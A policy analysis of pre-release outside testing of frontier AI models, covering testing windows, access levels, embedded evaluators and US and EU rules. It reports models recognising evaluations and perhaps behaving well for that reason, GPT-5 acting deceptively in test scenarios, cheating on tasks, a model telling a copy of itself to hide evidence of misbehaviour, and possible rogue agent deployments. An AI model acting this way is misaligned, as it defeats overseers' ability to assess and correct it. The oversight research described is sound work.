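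A developer can also claim the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets three conditions, which the developer applies to each risk separately. The developer must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way from an earlier, fully assessed model. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that could materially raise the risk.

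Opus 4.6 would meet the benchmark condition more easily for some risks than for others. On one of Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, it scored 0.612, practically the same as Opus 4.5's 0.604. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, Anthropic reports that the model's average first-attempt success rate rose from 0.79 to 0.93, which would be hard to call negligible. If the exception did not apply to hacking, CAISI's one week was a quarter of the Code's figure for a risk on which the model had clearly advanced.

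Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that. Meeting the benchmark with four weeks of outside testing on the finished model would have taken up half of the first interval and about two fifths of the second. Developers can avoid the delay by giving testers an earlier checkpoint while training continues. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a great deal in 20 business days, so testers may evaluate a model quite different from the one the public gets.

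A developer can therefore have a legitimate reason for a short window if it wants outsiders to test something close to the final version and won't delay the launch. Developers can ease the time pressure by giving testers an early checkpoint for building the tests and a late one for running them. UK AISI did something similar with Opus 4.6, working mainly on an early snapshot and later confirming that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

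### What testers cannot do in a few days

Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, testers can find obvious weaknesses using public benchmarks and existing methods of attack. Testers usually lack the time to invent new tests, adapt old ones, build software that lets the model show its full ability, or repeat failed runs. Any error is therefore likely to underestimate the model. If an agent fails a task because the tester's software crashed, the score is the same as if the task had been too hard.

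In its September 2024 report, METR found that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini exceeded the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. Small improvements to the software around the models had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR might have fixed them and reported higher scores, or found that the models really could not do those tasks.

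The clearest case is Apollo's attempt to test Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment. Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another two days later. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often said it was probably being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone, so Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. In a statement printed in Anthropic's system card, Apollo told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

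Anthropic released the model on February 5, which left Apollo eight working days after the weekend when it got its first checkpoint. Chen understands from Apollo that it had less time to test than the dates suggest. A window of 20 business days starting the Monday after that weekend would have run to about February 20, two weeks after the launch. It is uncertain whether that would have been enough, because Apollo did not estimate how long its experiments would take, and it did not write that Anthropic had refused it more time. Apollo may also have been short of staff, or may have doubted that any test would work on a model so alert to testing.

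UK AISI, by contrast, reached findings about the same model's alignment in only three working days. It ran simulated research tasks and compared the results with those for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It saw no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two older models. In UK AISI's tests, it had also become less likely to mention being tested, doing so in only 2.3% of interactions, though Apollo's different tests produced many such remarks. But when UK AISI showed it pairs of conversations and asked which one was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5.

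UK AISI knew that this weakened its result. It cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that the model might behave differently in a simulation than when given a real chance at sabotage. Apollo had met much the same difficulty and drawn a stricter conclusion. Their positions are closer than they look, because UK AISI reported what it observed on its tasks, whereas a formal assessment would have required Apollo to judge the model's alignment.

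A week can be plenty of time to find dangerous abilities, since a tester can report a success as soon as the model achieves one. In its week with Opus 4.6, CAISI gave the model hundreds of hacking challenges and studied how well it helped human specialists with real tasks. This work uncovered several previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It takes longer to establish that a model is not dangerous, because the tester has to rule out other explanations for its good behaviour.

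Short windows therefore do the most harm when the existing tests no longer work on a model. A tester can rerun working tests in three days and compare the scores, but needs weeks to replace tests that have stopped working, as Apollo's had. An outside opinion would also be most valuable then, because the developer's own tests may have stopped working for the same reason.

Some of the missing scrutiny can come later. Anthropic published a separate report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk five days after the launch, and METR (2026) reviewed it that March. One of the report's main claims, based partly on external testing, was that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. With Apollo's work set aside, UK AISI's were the only outside tests in the system card designed to look for misalignment. METR's review was a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but customers were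 already using the model.

### Windows that nobody disclosed

The disclosed windows are probably not typical. Chen included only models with a published duration, and he warns that many others had outside evaluations of unknown length. Testers tend to mention a short window as a caveat, so that readers do not put too much weight on their results, as METR did when it wrote that its work on o3 had taken "only three weeks". Testers with ample time have no such reason to mention it, so the windows disclosed in system cards and testers' reports could be shorter than average.

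Company surveys probably have the opposite bias. The Future of Life Institute recorded the *longest* continuous access each company had given any outside tester before release, so a single generous arrangement is enough to produce a high figure. The longest access was more than two weeks and at most three for OpenAI's GPT-5, more than three weeks and at most five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4.

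If these answers are accurate, xAI gave testers much more time than OpenAI did and is the only company certain to have given more than 20 business days. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind named the testers, so outsiders can't check the figures with them. OpenAI's answer is easier to trust because it matches METR's published account. Google DeepMind had been similarly vague before, when it wrote that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024. The Institute's entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro also refers to a version named "Preview 05-06". If that preview was already public, some of the testing time may have come before the model's full release but after customers had started using it.

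The Institute recorded no duration for Anthropic, only the date on which UK AISI received Sonnet 4.5. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The gap for Meta is the most serious, because Meta had published evidence of outside red-teaming by the end of 2024 and then refused to sign the EU Code. A sharp fall in outside testing at Meta in 2025 would be evidence about both American pressure and the Code. But without a duration for any of its models, Meta's silence could equally mean that it stopped inviting testers or stopped writing about them.

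The date a developer gives its own staff wide access to a model also matters as a deadline for testing. METR has argued that a frontier model can do harm while only its developer has it. According to the Institute, OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had made the model widely available to its staff, while xAI's finished before that stage. For risks that arise before release, METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came partly or wholly too late, and xAI's claimed schedule, if true, was better.

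Information about testing time is most incomplete for the months when pressure returned. The last dated window in the table is for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, just before the press reported that the White House was considering mandatory clearance. In its June account of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists what OpenAI provided but gives no start date, deadline or number of days. The forestalling hypothesis predicts that METR had longer with GPT-5.6 Sol than the two weeks it had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI and METR could confirm or refute by publishing the dates when testing started and ended.

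## What outside testers could see and do

A long access window is little use if testers can only do what any customer could do after launch. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat time as one of three parts of access, alongside what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. They proposed this scheme in January 2026 because the EU Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

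### Ways into a model

With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer would, but the developer can lift some of the customer's restrictions. The developer can supply checkpoints from several stages of training, show the raw chain of thought, or let the tester switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It can also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If an ordinary model declines to plan an attack on a computer network, the tester cannot tell whether it has the ability to do so. The helpful-only version is much more likely to show whether it does.

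Grey-box access lets testers see and change some of the model's workings. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) and change how it selects words. They can also see how the filters classified a particular prompt and read log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to write each word.

Log-probabilities help testers find rare behaviour. Suppose a model would give a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it, but a tester who has log-probabilities and knows which answer to look for can calculate its likelihood directly.

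White-box access covers the whole model. A tester can read and alter its activations, the internal signals that pass through it as it works. They can also compute gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output, and train the model towards any goal.

The information a developer can share falls into four groups: training data, the settings and tools of the released product, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For test results, minimal information is little more than an assurance, such as that the developer's findings don't contradict the tester's. Substantial information adds the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive information includes full reports and transcripts. With transcripts, a tester could notice that a developer had tested a model only with its safeguards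 on, which would make the model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them.

### Three access levels and what each can miss

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and a switch for the filters | Mostly minimal, but more detailed on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
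| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over word choice, log-probabilities and the filters' verdicts | Non-public product settings and detailed testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training goals and the filters themselves | Make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

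At AL1, a tester can miss a dangerous ability that the model does not readily show. For example, the model may know a good deal of virology but need some fine-tuning before it applies that knowledge to a practical problem. A customer allowed to fine-tune the model, or a thief with a copy, could get help that the tester never saw. A tester can also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, because nobody can try every input.

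AL2 makes hidden abilities easier to find, but the tester still judges the model mainly by what it writes, which might not reveal that it is deliberately underperforming. At AL3, a tester could look for signs of deception in the activations. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly available models in which changing a model's internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. They know of no outside tester who has tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the case for AL3 depends on results from openly available ones.

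Even at AL3, a tester could miss dangers that arise from how a company uses its model. An AI agent may do damage because its test environment has a security flaw, or because the company's monitoring does not cover the computer the agent runs on. AL3 includes some information about internal safeguards, but a tester cannot tell from a company's access rules whether its staff follow them.

More access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities let a tester reach a statistically sound result with fewer attempts, which helps if time is short. But gradients are of little use to a tester who has only three days to learn how to use them, and some backdoors would remain very hard to find with black-box access, no matter how much the developer revealed about the training data.

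The scale has weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice" and AL2 to "the state of the art", but they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. Their precedents for AL2 include fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over word choice, but companies offered these at various times, so the precedents don't show that any one tester had all of AL2 at once. They also describe AL1 as involving "minimal time" but set its minimum at 20 business days. Read strictly, that minimum would put nearly every evaluation with known dates below AL1 on time alone. The scale is more useful for rating model access and information, with time considered separately.

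### Why developers limit access

Security is the first of three main reasons developers limit access. A tester who learns how to get past a model's filters has knowledge that criminals would want, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Attackers can also target testers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

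Companies also limit testers' access to protect trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and a description of the training data could help a rival copy the model. A tester who works with several companies may also carry ideas between them unintentionally, even under a non-disclosure agreement. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

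The third reason is staff time. Someone at the company has to negotiate the terms, set up the accounts and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

Charnock and colleagues propose remedies for all three. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers send it commands, including some grey-box and white-box ones, without giving them a copy. It can issue accounts that expire, record what testers do, show the most sensitive papers only on its own premises, and give each tester only the access the work requires. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and a single contact could handle the questions. More ambitious tools would let testers run calculations on data without seeing it, but these are still slow and cumbersome for large models.

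They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today and unlikely to pose significant security risks. That seems plausible for log-probabilities and product settings, but it is less obvious for unrestricted fine-tuning, which can remove a model's safeguards and which they list as a security risk. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already accept outside testing voluntarily. But companies have mostly accepted black-box testing, which is little evidence of what they would gain from allowing more.

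### METR's access to OpenAI's models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, 17 days before the veto of SB 1047. From then on, OpenAI could grant or refuse outsiders a view of the raw chain of thought, so there is almost no pre-veto period with which to compare later access to it.

METR's early evaluations of these models were black-box tests, often on unfinished versions. It tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, and says it also had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before that model's launch. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but METR had time to test the model only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it expected more effort to produce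 higher scores.

The o1 and o3 evaluations belong below AL1, mainly because METR knew too little about the models. AL1 requires the developer to make statements about its own test results, and METR did not introduce its "assurance checklist", a list of questions to obtain such statements, until GPT-5. It is less clear how much of o1's and o3's reasoning METR could read. Charnock and colleagues describe chain-of-thought access as a recent improvement, which suggests that testers previously saw less of models' reasoning.

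METR had clearly better access for its evaluation of GPT-5 than for earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR received all the key background information it requested and could read the model's reasoning in some of its assessments. In the checklist, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique that would drastically raise the model's performance. The system card reports that this information made METR much more confident than in its previous pre-release evaluations.

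METR had another model, based on o4-mini, use the reasoning text to review 789 of GPT-5's attempts at tasks, and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. METR's staff then read some of the reasoning themselves and found that it sometimes discussed whether GPT-5 was being tested. In one case GPT-5 correctly identified the exercise as a well-known METR challenge. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August adds that the automated review caught many cases of cheating.

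Apollo's tests of GPT-5 show even more clearly what deeper access can add. OpenAI let Apollo see the model's reasoning but limited how fast it could retrieve the text. In scenarios designed to provoke deception, GPT-5 acted deceptively about 4% of the time, compared with about 8% for o3. The helpful-only version did so 28% of the time. Apollo also found that GPT-5's reasoning was less likely to mention tests when the model misbehaved, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test. If Apollo had seen only the ordinary model's answers, it would have found the drop from 8% to 4% but not this reason to doubt it.

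Outside testers' access to GPT-5 came close to AL1. METR had some of the reasoning text and a set of assurances, but OpenAI does not report giving it the helpful-only version that Apollo used. METR thought future models might require stronger fine-tuning to bring out their full ability, and fine-tuning is part of AL2.

By June 2026, METR had more of what AL1 includes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without guardrails, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire from its joint assessment of four companies. OpenAI also described incidents from its internal use of the model, including some in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

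These terms meet AL1 for model access, and the incident reports exceed it, since AL1 requires only a list of the types of incident a company tracks. The terms do not meet AL2, because METR mentions neither fine-tuning nor log-probabilities.

METR found the incidents reassuring because they suggested that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour and was willing to report it. That argument holds only while models are bad at hiding their misbehaviour. If a later model showed fewer problems, it might be better behaved or have learned to avoid detection, and METR says that testers could not determine which from a traditional pre-release test. To find out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

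### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR lists its past evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. They include partnerships on Anthropic's models from 2023 onwards, but none between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Between those dates, METR instead reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports, in October 2025 and in March and May 2026, checking whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions. A reviewer of such reports may run few tests, but can see how the company reasons about a danger.

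METR lists no partnership on an individual Google or Meta model, but both companies took part in the joint assessment of early 2026, when METR examined their best internal models alongside Anthropic's and OpenAI's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it learned enough about the four companies' designs to establish that their best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could not have proved this by prompting the models alone. The finding allowed METR to be more confident that monitoring a model's written reasoning would catch serious plots.

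METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR credits the depth of its access for this conclusion, which it could state without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

Meta's participation in the exercise fits poorly with the forestalling hypothesis. The assessment took place in February and March 2026, when federal pressure was low. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so the Code's commitment to use outside evaluators did not bind it. It still had duties under the AI Act, so European law may have influenced its decision to take part.

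Less is known about outside testing at xAI than at the other companies. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It says that xAI has provided access and free usage, which could mean no more than free use of a public model. xAI claimed to have given unnamed testers more than five weeks with Grok 4. The public does not know whether those testers saw the chain of thought or had a version without safeguards, and a week with both could reveal more than five weeks with an ordinary chatbot.

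Google DeepMind also left its testers unnamed. Secrecy can be legitimate, for instance if a tester works on biological weapons and fears becoming a target. A developer could still publish the terms of access without naming the tester.

### Control over the findings

Deep access does not help the public much if a tester cannot report what it found. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR says it changed nothing important because of this review. METR was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on public information.

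Under terms like these, deeper access can give the developer more control over the result. A tester whose conclusion rests on confidential incident reports needs permission to publish it, and the most worrying conclusions are likely to rest on such reports. METR considers it reasonable for companies to protect technical details. It has not reported that OpenAI misused its power to withhold permission, but the public has to rely on an understanding that OpenAI could abandon.

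Another problem is that a tester given an early checkpoint may report honestly on a version that nobody outside the company will use, as METR did with o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their o1 results as a partial assessment at one point in time.

Brundage and colleagues offer a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for that do not exist yet. METR's work on GPT-5 fits the lowest level, because METR could not check OpenAI's assurances for itself. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people moving between a developer and its auditor wait before starting the new job. Staff from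 METR and Apollo contributed to the paper, so it partly reflects what testers want.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after several incidents involving their own AI agents, two leading developers promised to give outside evaluators access closer to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same on September 12. At the end of the month, the White House accord encouraged companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but did not require employee-level access.

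Apollo had been arguing for such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that a model can do harm before its release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. A second Apollo post, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposes that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to prove or disprove them. It warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to do this work itself.

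Anthropic acted first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access that would let it watch training and speak to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has many other clients and may not need Anthropic's money, but the joint group gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

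METR fits the evaluators' standard better. It takes no payment for this work, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

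The METR team has six members, according to industry comments in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One commenter, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought six people could not audit a company like Anthropic because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them there than not. A small team can learn a great deal by thoroughly checking a few important claims, as Apollo recommends, but it cannot vouch for the rest.

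OpenAI was slower to give outside testers access. In October it let a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had already done a similar exercise at Anthropic by March. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire.

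In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. But he judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker promise. He hoped that he was wrong and that the first phase would lead to more.

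A dispute over dismissals also cast doubt on how freely OpenAI's staff could speak to outsiders. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public cannot tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator with an employee's badge would learn less than the access terms suggest.

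By December 2026, outside evaluators were working at Anthropic with employee-like access, and OpenAI had contracts for narrower access. Employee-like access does not fit neatly on Charnock and colleagues' scale. It goes beyond AL3 by letting evaluators interview staff and observe decisions during training. But employees do not automatically have permission to inspect a model's activations, so an embedded evaluator could lack some of AL3's tools. The public also had few results to judge. By early November, METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing presented as the embedded team's own assessment.

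### Depth and time compared

METR's time with OpenAI's models and the depth of its access both increased up to GPT-5, then diverged. METR had much longer with GPT-5 than with o1-preview and learned much more about it. It then had less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its access to GPT-5.6 Sol was deeper than to any earlier OpenAI model, but nobody has published how long that access lasted. At Anthropic, testers continued to get about a week or less before each launch for which dates are known, while METR's reviews and its work on internal monitoring gave it deeper access to the company.

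The forestalling hypothesis predicts that developers will reduce the hidden parts of access first when the threat of legislation recedes. METR's experience does not fit that prediction. OpenAI deepened METR's access for GPT-5 in July 2025, when federal pressure was low and the EU's duties had not begun. Four companies then opened their internal models to METR in early 2026, before the federal threat returned. Security concerns should also have led developers to reduce access, because a model without safeguards is more dangerous to share the more capable it is.

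This evidence has two limits. California's SB 53 still contained an audit requirement in mid-2025, so OpenAI had some reason to show legislators that voluntary testing worked, and it described METR's access in its public system card. METR is also unusually well known and well funded. A company could deepen METR's access while reducing a smaller tester's, and the smaller tester's contract might prevent it from complaining.

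Outside testers' access increased most between September and November 2026, when they went from testing models to working inside the companies. By then the federal threat had returned and the European Commission could impose fines, so the timing fits the hypothesis. But it could equally be explained by the companies' alarm at their own agents' behaviour.

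## Access for the US and British governments' testers

Government testers differ from METR and Apollo because they work for governments, which can write the laws that developers want to avoid. A government can also tell a developer which testers to admit. A government institute may therefore lose access because the company lost interest or because a government intervened, and only the company's loss of interest would support the forestalling hypothesis.

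### Slow beginnings under pressure

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presented the plan to Parliament. At the summit, governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models for safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The understanding was that leading companies would cooperate with pre-release tests, but they had signed no contract to do so.

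In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the companies had still not given UK AISI pre-release access. There is no sign that any government had told them to hold back, so the decision seems to have been their own. The forestalling hypothesis would predict little access, since Britain was not then threatening the companies with a law. But UK AISI was also only five months old, and a company might reasonably have doubted that it could keep an unreleased model secure or test it well.

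Anthropic gave UK AISI access soon afterwards. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. By then, Labour was expected to win the British election in July and was promising binding rules for the most powerful models, so Anthropic may have thought a British law was becoming more likely. The company may also just have needed a few months to arrange the test.

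The first American agreements came on August 29, 2024, the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a legally non-binding memorandum giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI on its feedback to the two companies.

The timing fits the forestalling hypothesis, since a company can point to voluntary federal testing as a reason not to pass a state law. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Jackson he hoped the work would offer "a framework that the rest of the world can build on". But the American institute had existed only since February, and access to unreleased models takes time to negotiate, so the two sides may just have finished negotiating in late August. The companies' later conduct is better evidence, because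 they could have let the memoranda lapse once Newsom vetoed the bill.

### Testing after the veto and the repeal

Anthropic and OpenAI continued to give the two governments' testers access to their models. On November 19, 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, announced a joint evaluation with its US counterpart of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes had tested the model before Anthropic released it that October. Their partial assessment of OpenAI's o1 followed in December, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had won the election.

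The US institute continued to test models after Biden's order was repealed in January 2025. The repeal could have ended the testing, because the institute had taken its priorities from the order, but its access depended on agreements with the companies, which the repeal did not cancel. The institute became CAISI that June. In November, for example, it spent a week testing Claude Opus 4.5.

UK AISI also continued to have access to models before release. It worked on the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 before their releases that autumn. In its review of the year, the institute wrote that it had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit", reflected in its new name, the AI Security Institute. In December, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quoted Kanishka Narayan, the AI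 minister, saying that the government worked directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use.

The report he was introducing, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, mostly covers leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its list of models cannot be used to count pre-release tests, because UK AISI did not exist in 2022 and so must have tested the oldest models after their release, and because it also tested some models that anyone could download.

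Companies had reasons to admit UK AISI that did not depend on a British law. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Gemini. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. In the earlier illustration, this feedback would be part of the private benefit that keeps some testing going when there is no threat of law.

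Pressure for a frontier law was low in Washington and London for nearly all of 2025, yet neither institute is known to have lost access to a company's models that year. This is some evidence against the forestalling hypothesis. The evidence would be stronger if the testers were private, because on Lyon's account a government may promote voluntary schemes when it cannot or will not pass a law. Also, no one outside the institutes and companies knows how many models the testers requested but did not get.

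### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Five companies, not including Meta, now had announced agreements with the US government's testers.

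Google DeepMind and xAI both told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that outsiders tested their models for weeks, but they did not name the testers. The newly announced agreements identify at least one body that can test the two companies' models before release, but not how long it will have to test each model.

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. That is about two a month since August 2024. The total appears to include tests before and after release. NIST did not break it down by year, so CAISI could have done most of the work in 2025 or in the spring of 2026, after the government had become alarmed about hacking.

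The announcement gives more detail about the depth of access. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it could measure what the models were able to do, including tasks they would normally refuse. CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. A private tester would struggle to match this when assessing, for example, whether a model could help someone attack a military network. NIST did not mention fine-tuning or access to a model's internal workings.

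The older agreements changed to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NIST did not say which terms changed. The renegotiation may have given CAISI more access, narrowed its work to national security, or both.

The announcement came one day after the first press reports that the White House was considering mandatory review of new models. The parties could not have negotiated three such agreements in a day, so those reports cannot have prompted them. Google, however, was one of the companies that officials had briefed that spring on a possible mandate, and it signed at about that time, as the forestalling hypothesis predicts. Microsoft and xAI also signed, but press accounts do not name them among the companies briefed.

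The government had its own reasons to want the agreements. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but released only to selected partners, had alarmed some officials. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements helped the center expand its work "at a critical moment". Access widened in May, and either the government or the companies could have initiated the change.

### From 90 days to "up to" 30

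Trump had planned to sign an order on AI testing on May 21. An earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days with an advanced model before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Industry reportedly asked for 14 days. Trump called off the signing, saying he disliked parts of the order and worried that it might cause American companies to lose their lead over China. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he reportedly did so after calls from industry leaders and from David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser.

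The version he signed on June 2 allows for up to 30 days. The government reduced its request after lobbying from people who thought it too burdensome. The lobbying is evidence that at least part of the industry did not want to give the government three months, even when mandatory review was under discussion. That is compatible with the forestalling hypothesis, under which a company offers only as much testing as it needs to avoid something worse. But a company that was not thinking about future laws would also object to a three-month wait. The industry was also not united, since OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing on the day of the order.

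*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the process to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early.

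Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to *other trusted partners*. Press accounts, including Prairie Public's, describe them as coming before public release. If a company gives a model to the government on July 1, to selected banks and security firms on July 31, and to the public on September 1, the government gets the full 30 days but has the model for two months before the public does. Giving the government the model only one day before the trusted partners would still be within "up to" 30 days.

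Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the order's figure is close to the 20 business days in the European Code of Practice. But the order's figure is a maximum, while the Code's is a minimum for most risks, so a developer could satisfy the order with a window far too short for the Code.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks, on X, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new models. His argument makes sense if a developer hands over a nearly finished model while it completes its own tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a full 90-day review of a finished Opus 4.6 would have delayed its release, whereas a 30-day review would have fitted easily.

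Sacks also argued, based on his discussions with the White House, that the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The order does not use that test and leaves the threshold to the NSA's process. The threshold is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer withheld a model that qualified.

The process also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order gives CAISI no role by name. NIST is one of several bodies that the leading agencies must consult. A month earlier, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing, so the NSA had gained influence at CAISI's expense, at least on hacking.

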